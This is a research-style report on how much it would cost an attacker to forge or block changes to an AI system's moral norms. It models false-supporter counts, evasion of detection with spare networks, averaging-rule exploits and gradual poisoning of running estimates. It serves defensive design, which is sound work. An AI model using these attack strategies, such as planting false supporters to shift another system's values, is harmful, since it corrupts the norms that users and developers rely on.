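# What it costs to fake a moral shift: attacker cost models for persistence and breadth requirements on AI norm updates

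## The filter, the attacker and how the cost is counted

Public morality changes, and an AI system that talks to millions of people has to act on some version of it. Within a few lifetimes, opinion in many countries turned against child labour and towards same-sex marriage. A system whose moral rules predated those shifts would be applying views that most of its users no longer held. One remedy is a *norm update*, a change in the moral rules or values an AI system acts on, made in response to evidence about people's current moral views.

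The remedy has a weakness, because anyone who can fake the evidence can change the rules. A developer might therefore add a *filter*, a rule that decides whether an apparent moral shift may cause an update. The filter can mistakenly accept a shift that never happened, as when a company fills opinion panels with invented respondents and the AI comes to treat the company's product as harmless. It can also reject a real shift and leave the AI enforcing a morality that people have given up. An attacker can try to cause either error. *Forging* means making the filter accept a false shift, and *blocking* means preventing it from accepting a real one. A filter that is too strict will reject real shifts even without an attacker.

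In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on AI and changing human values, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor hold back legitimate change. On this view, refusing a norm update is not automatically the safe choice. She also describes how AI systems might hold back legitimate change. When people turn their values into explicit criteria, they focus on what the criteria capture and get worse at noticing what the criteria leave out. A hiring system that ranks applicants by a firm's stated criteria will pass over the unusual candidate who might have shown a human reader that the criteria were incomplete. An AI that applies a fixed list of moral rules to everyone could do the same on a far larger scale. If Ammann is right, every month that a filter delays a real change does some harm, which a designer has to weigh against the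 protection the filter provides.

### How developers revise norms today

At present, people make these decisions by review, and no developer appears to let an automatic filter change its models' norms. OpenAI sets out its intended model behaviour in a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different functions approves the final text. Most updates start from public feedback, problems that staff see in development, changes in safety policy or new products. The newest revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, dated 18 August 2026, mainly concerns teenagers, false premises and clarity about what the model can do. Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company presents as the final authority on its vision for its model Claude. People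 inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. More than a dozen external reviewers commented, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), and one of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not claim the document comes from the governed. Anthropic has also held talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*.

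The process most similar to this filter is an OpenAI experiment, *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, each of whom ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 contested prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Where the rankings diverged, a fully automated loop drafted changes to the Spec and kept the drafts that improved agreement with the participants. Staff weighed these proposals against safety policy and against risks that the data could not show, such as mass manipulation, then adopted some and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI worried that a process with many automated parts might not offer enough legitimacy, and conceded that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time. The process would closely resemble the filter if it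 dropped the staff review and added a rule about how long and how widely a preference must hold.

No published model of that exact filter appears to exist either. The model below combines parts of work on systems with a similar structure: open networks with defenses against fake identities, learning algorithms that an adversary feeds bad data, and ranking systems that reward agreement across opposed camps. The formulas that join those parts are newly derived, and nobody has tested them on a working filter.

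### The settings of the filter

Suppose the question is whether farming octopuses for food is wrong, and the filter measures opinion each month in several groups, such as regions, faiths or age bands.

The *support threshold*, θ, is the share of a group that must hold the new view for that group to count. With θ at 50%, a region counts in full if 52% of its people condemn octopus farming, but not at all if 48% do. The *breadth threshold*, k of G, means that the shift must appear in at least k of the G recognised groups. With θ still at 50% and a breadth threshold of 7 of 10, the shift fails the test if 95% of people in six groups condemn octopus farming but only 40% do in the other four, even though 73% of the whole public condemns it if the groups are of equal size.

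The *persistence window*, W, is how long the shift must last before the filter accepts it. With W at 24 months, the filter would not accept a majority that forms after a shocking documentary and fades by the following spring. The model uses the stricter option of restarting the window after a single monthly reading below the threshold.

*Hysteresis* is a rule that makes an accepted update harder to reverse than a simple threshold would. For example, a household thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around a single temperature. A filter could likewise adopt the octopus norm once support reaches 50% and drop it only if support falls below 40%. This protects a real change from noise in the readings, but it makes a forged change just as hard to reverse, which is a reason for caution.

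### What counts as manufactured

Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate by the process that produced it. One of her characters, Daniel, suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Another, Elsa, joins a cult that venerates jazz and instils the taste in her through coercive persuasion and drugs. Both end up with the same value, so the value cannot explain why only Elsa's case looks wrong. For Ammann, the difference lies in how far the person determined the process and whether they could have slowed, halted or redirected it. A third character, Finley, acquires the taste from a recommender system that keeps serving videos about jazz, and Ammann judges that case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She offers the test as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

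A filter that polls people records their answers but not how they came to hold their views. The model therefore uses a narrower definition, under which a shift is manufactured to the extent that the recorded support does not come from people who hold the view. The unit of forgery is the *false supporter*, an account, survey response or persona that the attacker controls and the filter counts as a person. An auditor could in principle check for false supporters, but not for self-determination.

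Paid advocacy mostly falls on the permitted side of both lines. If an industry pays canvassers and some householders change their minds, money caused the change, but the householders could have refused to listen. If an attacker instead pays panel members to give an answer they do not believe, the attacker controls the response, so it counts as a false supporter even though a real person typed it.

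Propaganda that convinces people is a harder case. Suppose a government lies to its population for three years and most people come to believe it, so their answers are now sincere. The change would fail Ammann's test to the extent that deception and pressure took away people's ability to steer it. Under the narrow definition, however, it is a genuine shift, and the filter should accept it. One may object that this rewards the most thorough manipulator. Part of the reply is that no filter can use sincere answers, however long or widely it collects them, to distinguish people convinced by lies from people convinced by argument. People also absorb the values of new colleagues and neighbours without choosing to, so a strict test of self-determination would disqualify a good deal of ordinary moral change. The first point seems right about what a filter can do, but neither point makes the propaganda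 acceptable. If convincing people costs less than inventing them, a rational attacker will convince them, and persistence and breadth requirements will offer no protection beyond that cost.

Anthropic's own rules prohibit deception about who is speaking. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that from 12 November 2026, the company's usage policy groups together its rules against deceptive political and commercial operations, including fake reviews, fake sites and bots that pose as humans. Clubic's example is a French advertising company that used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 sham news sites. Whether such articles count as forging depends on what the filter measures. A filter that polls people would register the articles only if readers came to agree with them. One that scans the web for signs of opinion might count them directly,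 and would be much easier to fool.

### What the attacker pays

*Attacker cost* is the least an adversary must spend, across all available strategies, to make the filter give the answer the adversary wants. If a new identity check makes fake accounts ten times more expensive but the price of bribing real panel members stays the same, the attacker cost rises no higher than the price of bribery.

The definition follows Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, who study networks such as Bitcoin that anyone can join without permission. The danger there is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Their function C(s,T) is the minimum new expenditure that gives an attacker the influence of s independent participants in each of T consecutive periods. They split it into three parts:

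C(s,T) = stock cost + flow cost + coordination overhead

The stock cost is what the attacker pays once to acquire a resource, and the flow cost is what it pays each period to keep using it. Two features of their setting do not fit an opinion filter neatly. First, identities in an open network cost almost nothing, and influence comes from a scarce resource such as computing power or capital, whereas an opinion filter would probably register its participants, making registration the scarce resource. Second, time enters their function only as T, the length of time the attacker must hold its influence, so it affects the total cost but is not counted as a cost itself.

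For a moral filter, it makes sense to count time separately from money and coordination. Even a rich attacker cannot shorten a 24-month window, so it has to start at least two years before it wants the result. In each of those months it faces a *detection hazard*, h, the chance per month that someone finds the campaign and removes its effect. Coordination covers the people, languages and cover stories that the attacker must keep consistent. Maleki and colleagues assume that this overhead grows more slowly than s multiplied by T, and point to mining pools and cloud-managed orchestration as support. That is plausible for machines running the same software, but less obviously true of a campaign that needs credible members in seven groups with different habits and vocabularies.

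Money, time and coordination do not convert into one another at a fixed rate, so this report defines the minimum cost as the least money an attacker could spend on a strategy that meets its deadline and needs no more coordination than it can manage. Under this definition, a party that faces an election in 12 months cannot forge a norm update through a 24-month window at any price, while the wait may barely hinder a state that plans in decades.

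The attacker pays to change a norm, which may not change the AI's behaviour. At the event the Harvard Gazette covered, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, conceded that Claude does not follow its constitution 100 percent of the time. The cost model ends when the norm is accepted, so it does not account for whether the AI then follows it.

### The reference filter

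A worked example needs numbers. The following are round figures for illustration, with no claim that any real population matches them.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Recognised groups (G) | 10 |
| Registered participants per group (N) | 100,000 |
| True support for the new view in each group (p) | 35% |
| Support threshold (θ) | 50% |
| Breadth threshold (k) | 7 of 10 |
| Persistence window (W) | 24 months |

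Each month the filter surveys participants drawn at random from each group's registered pool on whether they hold the new view. This basic form has no hysteresis.

How many false supporters does a forger need in one group? Start with N genuine participants, of whom pN hold the view. Add M false supporters who all claim to hold it. The pool grows to N + M and the apparent supporters to pN + M, so the group reaches the threshold when

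(pN + M)/(N + M) = θ

Multiplying out gives pN + M = θN + θM. Collecting the terms in M gives M(1 − θ) = N(θ − p), and therefore

M = N(θ − p)/(1 − θ)

With the reference values, M = 100,000 × 0.15/0.50 = 30,000 false supporters per group. Added to the 35,000 genuine supporters, they make 65,000 out of 130,000, which is exactly half. The attacker needs only seven of the ten groups, so the total is 210,000 false supporters. They make up about 23% of the pool in each attacked group. If true support varied between groups, the attacker would pick the seven closest to the threshold.

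The number of false supporters an attacker needs depends on the gap θ − p. At a 50% threshold, each percentage point of genuine support reduces that number by 2,000 per group, so a view that is already gaining support needs far fewer false supporters to reach the threshold than an unpopular one. The number also assumes that people are sampled randomly from the pool, that everyone sampled responds, and that false supporters always stick to the attacker's position. The same algebra shows how the number changes when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

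| Case | False supporters per group | Over seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values | 30,000 | 210,000 |
| True support is 45% | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| One false supporter in ten voices the old view, as cover | 37,500 | 262,500 |
| Half the genuine participants never answer, all the false ones do | 15,000 | 105,000 |
| The attacker takes over opponents' registrations and adds none | 15,000 | 105,000 |

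Non-response is probably the most worrying of these for a designer, because genuine people ignore surveys while an attacker can have every false account reply. If only one genuine participant in ten replied, 3,000 false supporters per group would be enough.

Sampling error, by contrast, raises the number of false supporters an attacker needs. The formula brings the expected share to exactly 50%, and a random sample from such a pool will fall short about half the time. With samples of 1,000, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an attacker who wanted a margin of two standard errors would need roughly 39,000 false supporters per group, and more to pass 24 monthly readings in a row. The figure of 210,000 leaves out this margin and doesn't include what each false supporter would cost. Taking over an opponent's registration halves the number the attacker needs, but stealing or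 renting a verified person's place may well cost more than twice as much as inventing someone.

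## How a longer persistence window changes the attacker's bill

### Protection against chance

A persistence window protects very well against random error. Suppose only 48% of a group hold the new view. A monthly survey of 1,000 people will then wrongly show a majority about one month in ten. If the months are independent, the chance of W false readings in a row is q^W, where q is the chance of a single false reading. In this example, the chance is about one in a thousand for three in a row and one in a million for six. Even if exactly half the group held the view, so that each reading was a coin toss, the group would pass 24 readings in a row only about once in 17 million attempts.

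Each extra month of window adds only one month to the wait for a real change but makes a false one 1/q times rarer. The same pattern appears in sequential change detection, the problem of noticing quickly that a stream of data has changed without raising too many false alarms. The classic method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page devised in the 1950s for quality control in factories. CUSUM keeps a running score that never drops below zero. Each new reading adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after a change to its probability without one. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold b. The average time to a false alarm is at least e^b readings, which grows exponentially with b. The average delay after a real change is roughly b/D, where D is the average amount that a reading adds after the change, so the delay grows only linearly.

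Suppose CUSUM has to distinguish a group at 49% from one at 51%, again with surveys of 1,000 people. D is then about 0.8 per month. With b at 10, the average time to a false alarm is at least 22,000 months, and CUSUM detects a real change after 12 or 13 months. Doubling b to 20 doubles the delay to about 25 months and raises the average time to a false alarm to more than 480 million months.

If sampling error were the only danger, a window of about six months would be enough, and the other eighteen months in the reference filter would need another justification. The calculation also depends heavily on the errors being independent from month to month. A leading question, or a panel with too many young people, will push every reading in the same direction, and no window can remove an error that repeats each month.

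People's own inconsistency is partly an error of this kind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answer to the same moral question. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical kidney patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes, and asked which should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions.

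On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the choice was harder, when they weighed more features and, to a modest degree, when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is more than random noise. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought, but their choices alone could not show which. The sessions spanned only about eight days on average, and the participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases, so the study cannot show how much moral opinion varies over 24 months.

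Still, its numbers suggest a problem for the filter. Suppose that everyone, whichever side they are on, gives the opposite of their usual answer with probability f. A group with true support of 35% will then show an average reading of

0.35(1 − f) + 0.65f = 0.35 + 0.30f

which is 36.8% if f is 6% and 41% if f is 20%. Inconsistency pulls the reading towards one half in every month of the window. It can't carry the group past 50% by itself, but it does part of a forger's work. By the formula for the reference filter, the forger would need 26,400 false supporters per group at the lower rate and 18,000 at the higher one, compared with 30,000 if everyone answered consistently. This is an extrapolation from kidney allocation to opinion polling, and people may waver less on questions they have thought about for years.

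### Resources that carry over and resources that run out

The formula q^W gives no protection against an attacker, because someone who controls enough accounts to produce one month's false reading can use the same accounts to produce the next. That makes q close to one, and so q^W is too. A longer window mainly forces the attacker to keep the accounts working for longer, and the cost of doing so depends on what the accounts consist of.

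Maleki and colleagues prove two theorems about C(s,T), the cost of holding the influence of s participants for T periods. The first covers systems where influence depends only on the total resources held, and where an attacker can divide those resources among identities, move them between identities and reuse them in the next period. If r is the smallest amount that keeps one participant active, the attacker buys s × r in the first period and needs no more after that, so the whole campaign costs at most s × r plus the coordination overhead. Per participant per period, the purchase costs r/T, which shrinks towards zero as the campaign gets longer. The overhead per participant per period shrinks too, because the theorem assumes that total overhead grows more slowly than s × T. The total cost therefore also grows more slowly than s × T, which is written C(s,T) = o(sT).

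The second theorem covers resources that each participant has to supply through a separate channel, such as a person's own attention. Each channel has a maximum rate, and its output can't be credited to another participant or saved for a later period. The attacker must therefore spend at least r on each of s participants in each of T periods, which gives C(s,T) ≥ c·sT with c = r. Both proofs take only a few lines because the results follow almost directly from the definitions. The second theorem applies to a resource only if its users have to spend afresh in every period, and whether any actual credential has that property is an empirical question.

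The classification that Maleki and colleagues draw up looks like this in outline:

| Resource | Does it carry over? | How the cost of influence grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mining hardware | Yes, and the owner can assign it to any identity | More slowly than s × T |
| Financial stake | Yes, and the owner can assign it to any identity | More slowly than s × T |
| Energy used in mining | No, miners use it up in each period | In proportion to T |
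| Trust links in a social network | Partly | Depends on the shape of the network |
| Computation tied to one device | No, each device serves one participant per period | At least in proportion to s × T |
| Live human participation | No, each person serves as one participant per period | At least in proportion to s × T |
| Accounts with a rate limit | No, if each is tied to a device or person | At least in proportion to s × T if tied; otherwise the attacker just opens more accounts |

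In an opinion filter, a false supporter could belong in either class. If people register once and software can answer the surveys, a false registration is like mining hardware. If everyone must appear in person each month, it is more like live participation. To illustrate the difference with invented prices, suppose a registration costs the attacker $10 and a monthly appearance costs $5. If software answers the surveys for free, the 210,000 false supporters in the reference filter cost $2.1 million for either a 24-month or a 60-month window. If they must all appear every month, they cost $27.3 million for 24 months and $65.1 million for 60.

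The reference filter comes close to the cheap case even if it requires live interviews, because it interviews only a sample. With 1,000 interviews per group, about 231 of the people it contacts in each attacked group will be false supporters, or roughly 1,615 over seven groups. At $5 each, they cost the attacker about $8,000 a month. Lengthening the window from 24 to 60 months would add only about $290,000 to a bill of $2.3 million. Maleki and colleagues mention a similar arrangement, in which fresh spending limits only a fraction β of the attacker's influence. They suggest that the cost may then grow in proportion to β × s × T, but leave the general case open. In this example β is less than 1%.

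A designer could fix this by requiring every registered participant to appear every month. But the million genuine participants would also have to appear, and at the same $5 a visit, this would cost them $5 million a month while costing the attacker about $1 million. Shorter renewal periods would raise both figures.

Even live participation may be less secure than the theorem assumes. Maleki and colleagues count World ID, which uses a biometric check to give each person a single credential, as live human participation only to the extent that holders can't sell or share the credential and software can't act in their place. They point out that people can resell verified identities or outsource the tasks, and that better automation raises the amount one channel can supply. An attacker with access to a good market in identities could get around the rule against transfers by buying them. They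 describe how quickly the guarantee weakens as these practices spread as an open problem. It may be the most important one for a filter that is supposed to run for years, because the credential might stop requiring a human before the persistence window closes.

### The risk of discovery

The theorems leave out the chance that someone finds the attacker. With that chance included, a longer window can add much more to the attacker's bill than the cost of running the campaign for extra months. The derivation below is new and makes the simple assumption that the campaign faces the same detection hazard h every month and has to restart the whole window after each discovery.

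The chance that one attempt survives W months is (1 − h)^W. At a hazard of 5% a month, that is 29% for a 24-month window and under 5% for a 60-month one. To find the expected length of the whole campaign, including failed attempts, let E(n) be the expected number of months until the attacker has completed n months in a row without discovery. It takes E(n − 1) months on average to complete the first n − 1, and then one more month. With probability h someone discovers the campaign in that month and the attacker has to begin again, so

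E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + h × E(n)

Rearranging gives E(n) = (E(n − 1) + 1)/(1 − h). Starting from E(0) = 0 and repeating the step W times gives

E(W) = ((1 − h)^(−W) − 1)/h

The same formula, with q in place of 1 − h, gives the expected wait to pass the filter by chance. If q is one in ten and the window is six months, that wait is over a million months. The expected wait is much shorter for an attacker with a 95% chance of success each month.

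| Detection hazard per month | 12-month window | 24-month window | 60-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 months | 27 months | 83 months |
| 5% | 17 months | 48 months | 414 months |
| 10% | 25 months | 115 months | about 5,550 months |

As a rule of thumb, a longer window starts to multiply the attacker's effort once it exceeds 1/h, the average time between discoveries. At a monthly hazard of 1%, discoveries come about 100 months apart, and even a five-year window takes a patient attacker less than seven years. At 5%, they come every 20 months, and lengthening the window from 24 months to 60 increases the attacker's time from four years to more than 34. A designer who does not know h therefore cannot tell whether a longer window will slow the attacker slightly or make the attack impractical.

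Discovery also raises the attacker's financial cost. If each discovery wipes out the attacker's accounts, the attacker needs (1 − h)^(−W) full sets of them on average. With a 5% monthly chance of discovery, that is 3.4 sets for a 24-month window and 21.7 for a 60-month window, or about $7.2 million and $45.6 million at $10 an account. In the theorem on reusable resources, the attacker pays for registrations only once, but here the attacker must pay again after each discovery.

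An attacker can avoid most restarts by running two separate networks, each big enough to carry the reading alone and replaceable within a month. The count then restarts only if investigators find both in the same month. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of that is 0.25% a month, and a 60-month window takes about 65 months instead of 414. The attacker pays for two networks at the start and about 6.5 replacements, or 8.5 networks in total, compared with 21.7 without a spare. For a 24-month window, the spare saves time but costs more, at about 4.5 networks compared with 3.4. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because networks under common control tend to share software, suppliers and habits, so finding one gives an investigator a good idea of what to look for next. But the exponential growth in the table depends on every discovery breaking the run, and a designer shouldn't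 assume that it will.

### How long real campaigns last

Past covert influence operations give some reason to doubt that the hazard is constant. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that planted forged documents and false stories across hundreds of websites, began in 2014 and was still active in early 2020, although Facebook had removed some of its accounts in 2019. At a constant hazard of 5% a month, fewer than one campaign in twenty would go undiscovered for five years. Doppelganger, another Russian operation, which clones the websites of well-known newspapers, became public in 2022 and was still running in September 2024, when the US Justice Department seized 32 of its domains.

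These cases are not a random sample, because long-lived operations attract more attention and nobody can count the ones that investigators never found. Neither operation had to keep registered survey participants in place month after month. But the cases do show that finding a campaign and removing its effect, which h combines, are separate events. Doppelganger survived exposure because its operators could register new domains. Similarly, if a filter's auditors publish a report but can't identify which survey responses were false, the attacker's run of months continues.

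The hazard also probably varies between attackers, which makes long windows less effective than the formula implies. Suppose half of all attackers face a hazard of 1% a month and the other half 10%. Using the average of 5.5%, the formula predicts that 26% of attempts will survive 24 months and 3% will survive 60. The true figures are 43% and 27%. A longer window quickly eliminates the careless half, but after that it stops only about 1% of the remaining attempts each month. Developers have most reason to fear the attackers who remain, because they are likely to include a state with a professional intelligence service.

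### An unbroken run or an average

A designer could average the readings over the window and compare the average with the threshold, instead of requiring every month to pass. This would give a forger more freedom, because high months could make up for low ones.

If the rule uses an average, the forger can skip months and make up for them later. To raise a 24-month average from 35% to 50% by working in only m months, the forger must raise the reading in each of those months to 0.35 + 0.15 × 24/m. The formula for false supporters then gives the numbers below. The last row adds a third rule, which uses the median month, so 13 of the 24 readings must pass.

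| Rule over 24 months | Months of activity | False supporters per group | Supporter-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month must pass | 24 | 30,000 | 720,000 |
| The average must pass, steady campaign | 24 | 30,000 | 720,000 |
| The average must pass, 12-month burst | 12 | 85,700 | 1.03 million |
| The average must pass, 6-month burst | 6 | 1.2 million | 7.2 million |
| The median month must pass | 13 | 30,000 | 390,000 |

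Short bursts are expensive here because each added account also enlarges the pool, so it raises the reading by less than the one before. An attacker can avoid this penalty by bribing real opponents to change their answers. Bribing 15,000 people a month for 24 months takes 360,000 payments per group, the same as bribing 60,000 a month for six. An attacker who pays per answer could therefore run the campaign in six months at no extra cost and spend much less time exposed to discovery.

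The larger difference between the two rules appears after false supporters are discovered. Under the unbroken-run rule, one month without them sends the attacker back to the beginning. Under an averaging rule, the same month lowers the final figure by only 0.6 percentage points, which the attacker can recover with slightly more effort in other months. Campaign length therefore grows exponentially only under the unbroken-run rule, unless auditors using an average can go back and remove the false readings. The unbroken-run rule is also harsher on genuine change, because a single bad month, accidental or engineered, restarts the clock for a real majority.

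### Averaging in financial markets

The best evidence on averaging comes from finance. Lending programs that run on a blockchain must price a borrower's collateral, and many use the price from an automated trading pool. Anyone can move that price by making a large trade. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) calculates the cost of doing so. In the common type of pool where the product of the two reserves stays constant, moving the price by a factor r costs the attacker y(√r + 1/√r − 2), where y is the pool's reserve of the currency used to quote the price. Doubling the price costs about 12% of that reserve.

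When a lender reads the price at a single moment, the attacker has to pay only once. According to *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026), an attacker took about $7.8 million in December 2020 from Warp Finance, a lending platform that used the current price from one pool with no averaging. The attacker needed no capital of its own because it could borrow the money for the trade and repay it within the same transaction.

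The usual remedy for price manipulation is a time-weighted average price. Park, Bastani and Kim (2022) say in *ACon²* that a longer averaging period makes manipulation harder because it dilutes an extreme price and gives other traders time to profit by trading against the distorted price until it returns to normal. The drawback is that the average price is out of date. The paper also cites research in which manipulators reduced their costs, even over long periods, by colluding with miners, who decide which transactions enter a block and could keep those other traders out.

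*Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid the trade-off by estimating the median price over a window and combining estimates from windows of different lengths. In tests on about 4.1 million prices, one version had 49.3% less delay than the time-weighted average. A median suits prices because a few extreme values hardly affect it. But an attacker on a moral filter doesn't need extreme values. Under a median rule, the attacker needs only a modest majority in just over half the months.

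Averaging may or may not invite short bursts, depending on how the cost of a single push rises with its size. In the trading pools that Müller and colleagues study, each further increase in the price costs more than the last until the price has tripled, and less after that. When a designer averages prices from several pools, an attacker who wants a large distortion may therefore do best to push a few of them very far. Their result concerns averages across pools, and they treat the cost of holding a distortion over time only as an extension of the model. With false survey accounts, the cost of each further percentage point keeps rising, so the steady campaign in the table was the cheapest way to beat an average.

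### What happened when Polymarket averaged its prices

A change at Polymarket, a betting platform, provides a natural experiment. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start, and nothing otherwise. Polymarket settled each contract on the price at a single moment. Someone who held the contract could therefore push the price to the winning side by buying or selling Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds.

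Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs that people did this. They studied trading on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange whose price closely tracks the one that decides the contracts. After the launch, net order flow there in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The rise was about 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, as expected if the trades carried no real information. In the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading, a side that the market had rated at least 90% likely to win lost 34% of the time when the late trades went against it, compared with 1% of the time in other periods. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods, mostly at the expense of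 ordinary bettors.

On 7 August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, taken over 30 seconds at first and over 60 seconds from 14 August. Under the 60-second average, a push confined to the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as it had before 7 August. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule.

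| Measure | Before the switch | Under the 60-second average |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in final-ten-second order flow over the level before Polymarket's contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| Defeats of a side rated at least 90% likely, when a large late push went against it | 27% | 2.5% |
| The same, in normal periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 suspected manipulators in suspicious periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

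Dai and colleagues checked whether the manipulators had responded by spreading their trades over the full minute, and found little sign of it. Some trading moved earlier, but it wasn't concentrated in the close contests, where moving the price could change the result. A longer contract seems to have had an effect similar to averaging. In an earlier comparison, Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which also settled on a single price at the time, was linked to a rise of only about 7% in late order flow.

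The profit figures probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers selected the 921 accounts partly because they had made at least $2,000 in suspicious periods before the switch, so their profits were likely to fall somewhat whatever Polymarket did. Only 323 of them were still trading the contract after the change. No comparison group kept the old rule. Manipulators might also have left because people were watching, since the first version of the study appeared on 30 June and Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July, both before the switch. The outcome data are harder to attribute to these other causes, because large late pushes still occurred after the switch but no longer changed who won.

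The experiment suggests that averaging works against an attacker who has to pay for every second of distortion. On an exchange, other traders make money by pushing a false price back, so holding it for a minute costs far more than reaching it for an instant, whereas nobody profits from correcting a false opinion poll. The manipulators' prize was also small, at around $5,000 per suspicious period in the first two months, so a modest rise in cost was enough to wipe it out. A company or government that wants to change an AI system's norms may value the result at many times the cost of the campaign. The Bitcoin manipulators apparently found it not worth spreading their attack over the whole window, but a company or government could do so at almost no extra cost if its false supporters are registrations that it bought once and can use every month.

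## Moving a learner gradually: memory length and the attacker's share of the data

The reference filter compares each month's reading with a fixed threshold, so an attacker gains nothing by approaching it slowly. Many systems that learn from a stream of data instead keep a running estimate of what is normal, ignore anything too far from it, and let everything else adjust the estimate. An attacker can move such an estimate a long way without submitting anything that looks unusual.

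Suppose an AI system keeps a running estimate of how wrong people think octopus farming is, on a scale from 0 (fine) to 10 (gravely wrong). The estimate stands at 3, and the system discards any answer more than 2 points from the estimate as a joke or a mistake. It would discard nines, so a forger who wants to raise the estimate to 9 can start by submitting fives. Once enough fives have pulled the estimate up to 3.1, the system will accept an answer of 5.1, and the forger can continue this way until the estimate reaches 9.

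### How far each false answer moves the estimate

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much effort this kind of attack takes. They studied a simple method for detecting intrusions in computer networks. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius r around the mean, or centroid, of n harmless data points, and flags any new point outside the sphere as an anomaly. Because traffic changes over time, the detector keeps updating the centroid. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) specify that only points inside the sphere can move it. The attacker knows the algorithm and the data, and can add points but can't alter existing ones.

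They measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, the distance the centroid has moved towards the attacker's target, counted in radii. In the octopus example the radius r is 2 points, so moving the estimate from 3 to 9 means D = 3. The attacker's best strategy is always to submit a point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the target. Each point lies one radius from the centroid, so it moves the centroid by one radius divided by the number of points in the mean.

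If the detector remembers everything, that number grows with each submission and the steps get smaller. After i attack points the displacement is at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

which means that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of n points and drops an old one for each new one, the steps never shrink. The displacement is then

D = i/n

and the attacker needs only nD points. Kloft and Laskov prove this for a detector that removes the current average, and show that it holds on average if the detector removes a random point. Removing the oldest point does not help either. They also tried removing whichever old point was most similar to the new one, which sounds harder to exploit, but in simulations the attacker still advanced at a steady rate.

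The table applies both formulas to a detector that starts with 1,000 points.

| Displacement wanted | Attack points with unlimited memory | Attack points with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 649 | 500 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Memory length matters a great deal for a large move and hardly at all for a small one. But unlimited memory also makes the learner slow to follow real change. If everyone's honest opinion moves at once to a new position, close enough for the system to accept the answers, a system that remembers all n earlier answers will have covered i/(n + i) of the distance after i new ones. To get halfway, it needs as much new data as it already holds. If answers arrive at a steady rate and the system has been running for 20 years, it will take another 20 years to get halfway and 180 to cover 90%. A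 system that removes the current average, with a window holding two years of answers, would get halfway in about 17 months and cover 90% in under five years. Kloft and Laskov note that remembering everything defeats the purpose of a detector that learns as it goes.

### An attacker who supplies only part of the data

These results assume that the attacker supplies every new point. That would be unusual for a network and even more unusual for an opinion survey, so Kloft and Laskov also analyse an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the new data. The rest comes from honest users, whose data stay centred on the original position.

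On average, a false point pushes the estimate forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest point pulls it back by D/n, because the estimate is now D radii away from where honest data lie. The expected displacement therefore changes with each new point, honest or false, according to

E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + (ν − (1 − ν)E(D_i))/n

The push stays the same size while the pull grows with distance, so the attacker makes good progress at first and then slows down. The exact solution is

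E(D_i) = (1 − c_i) × ν/(1 − ν), where c_i = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i

As i grows, c_i shrinks to zero and the expected displacement approaches ν/(1 − ν), the ratio of false data to honest data. An attacker who wants a displacement of D radii must therefore supply at least D/(1 + D) of the data, which is a third for half a radius, half for one radius and three quarters for three radii.

Below that share, prolonging the attack gains little. In the reference filter, false supporters make up about 23% of each attacked group, or 0.3 for every honest participant. An attacker with the same share of the octopus survey could raise the estimate by at most 0.3 radii, from 3 to 3.6. With a window of 1,000, it would achieve 90% of that increase after about 3,000 answers, some 700 of them its own. Continuing indefinitely would add less than a tenth of a point.

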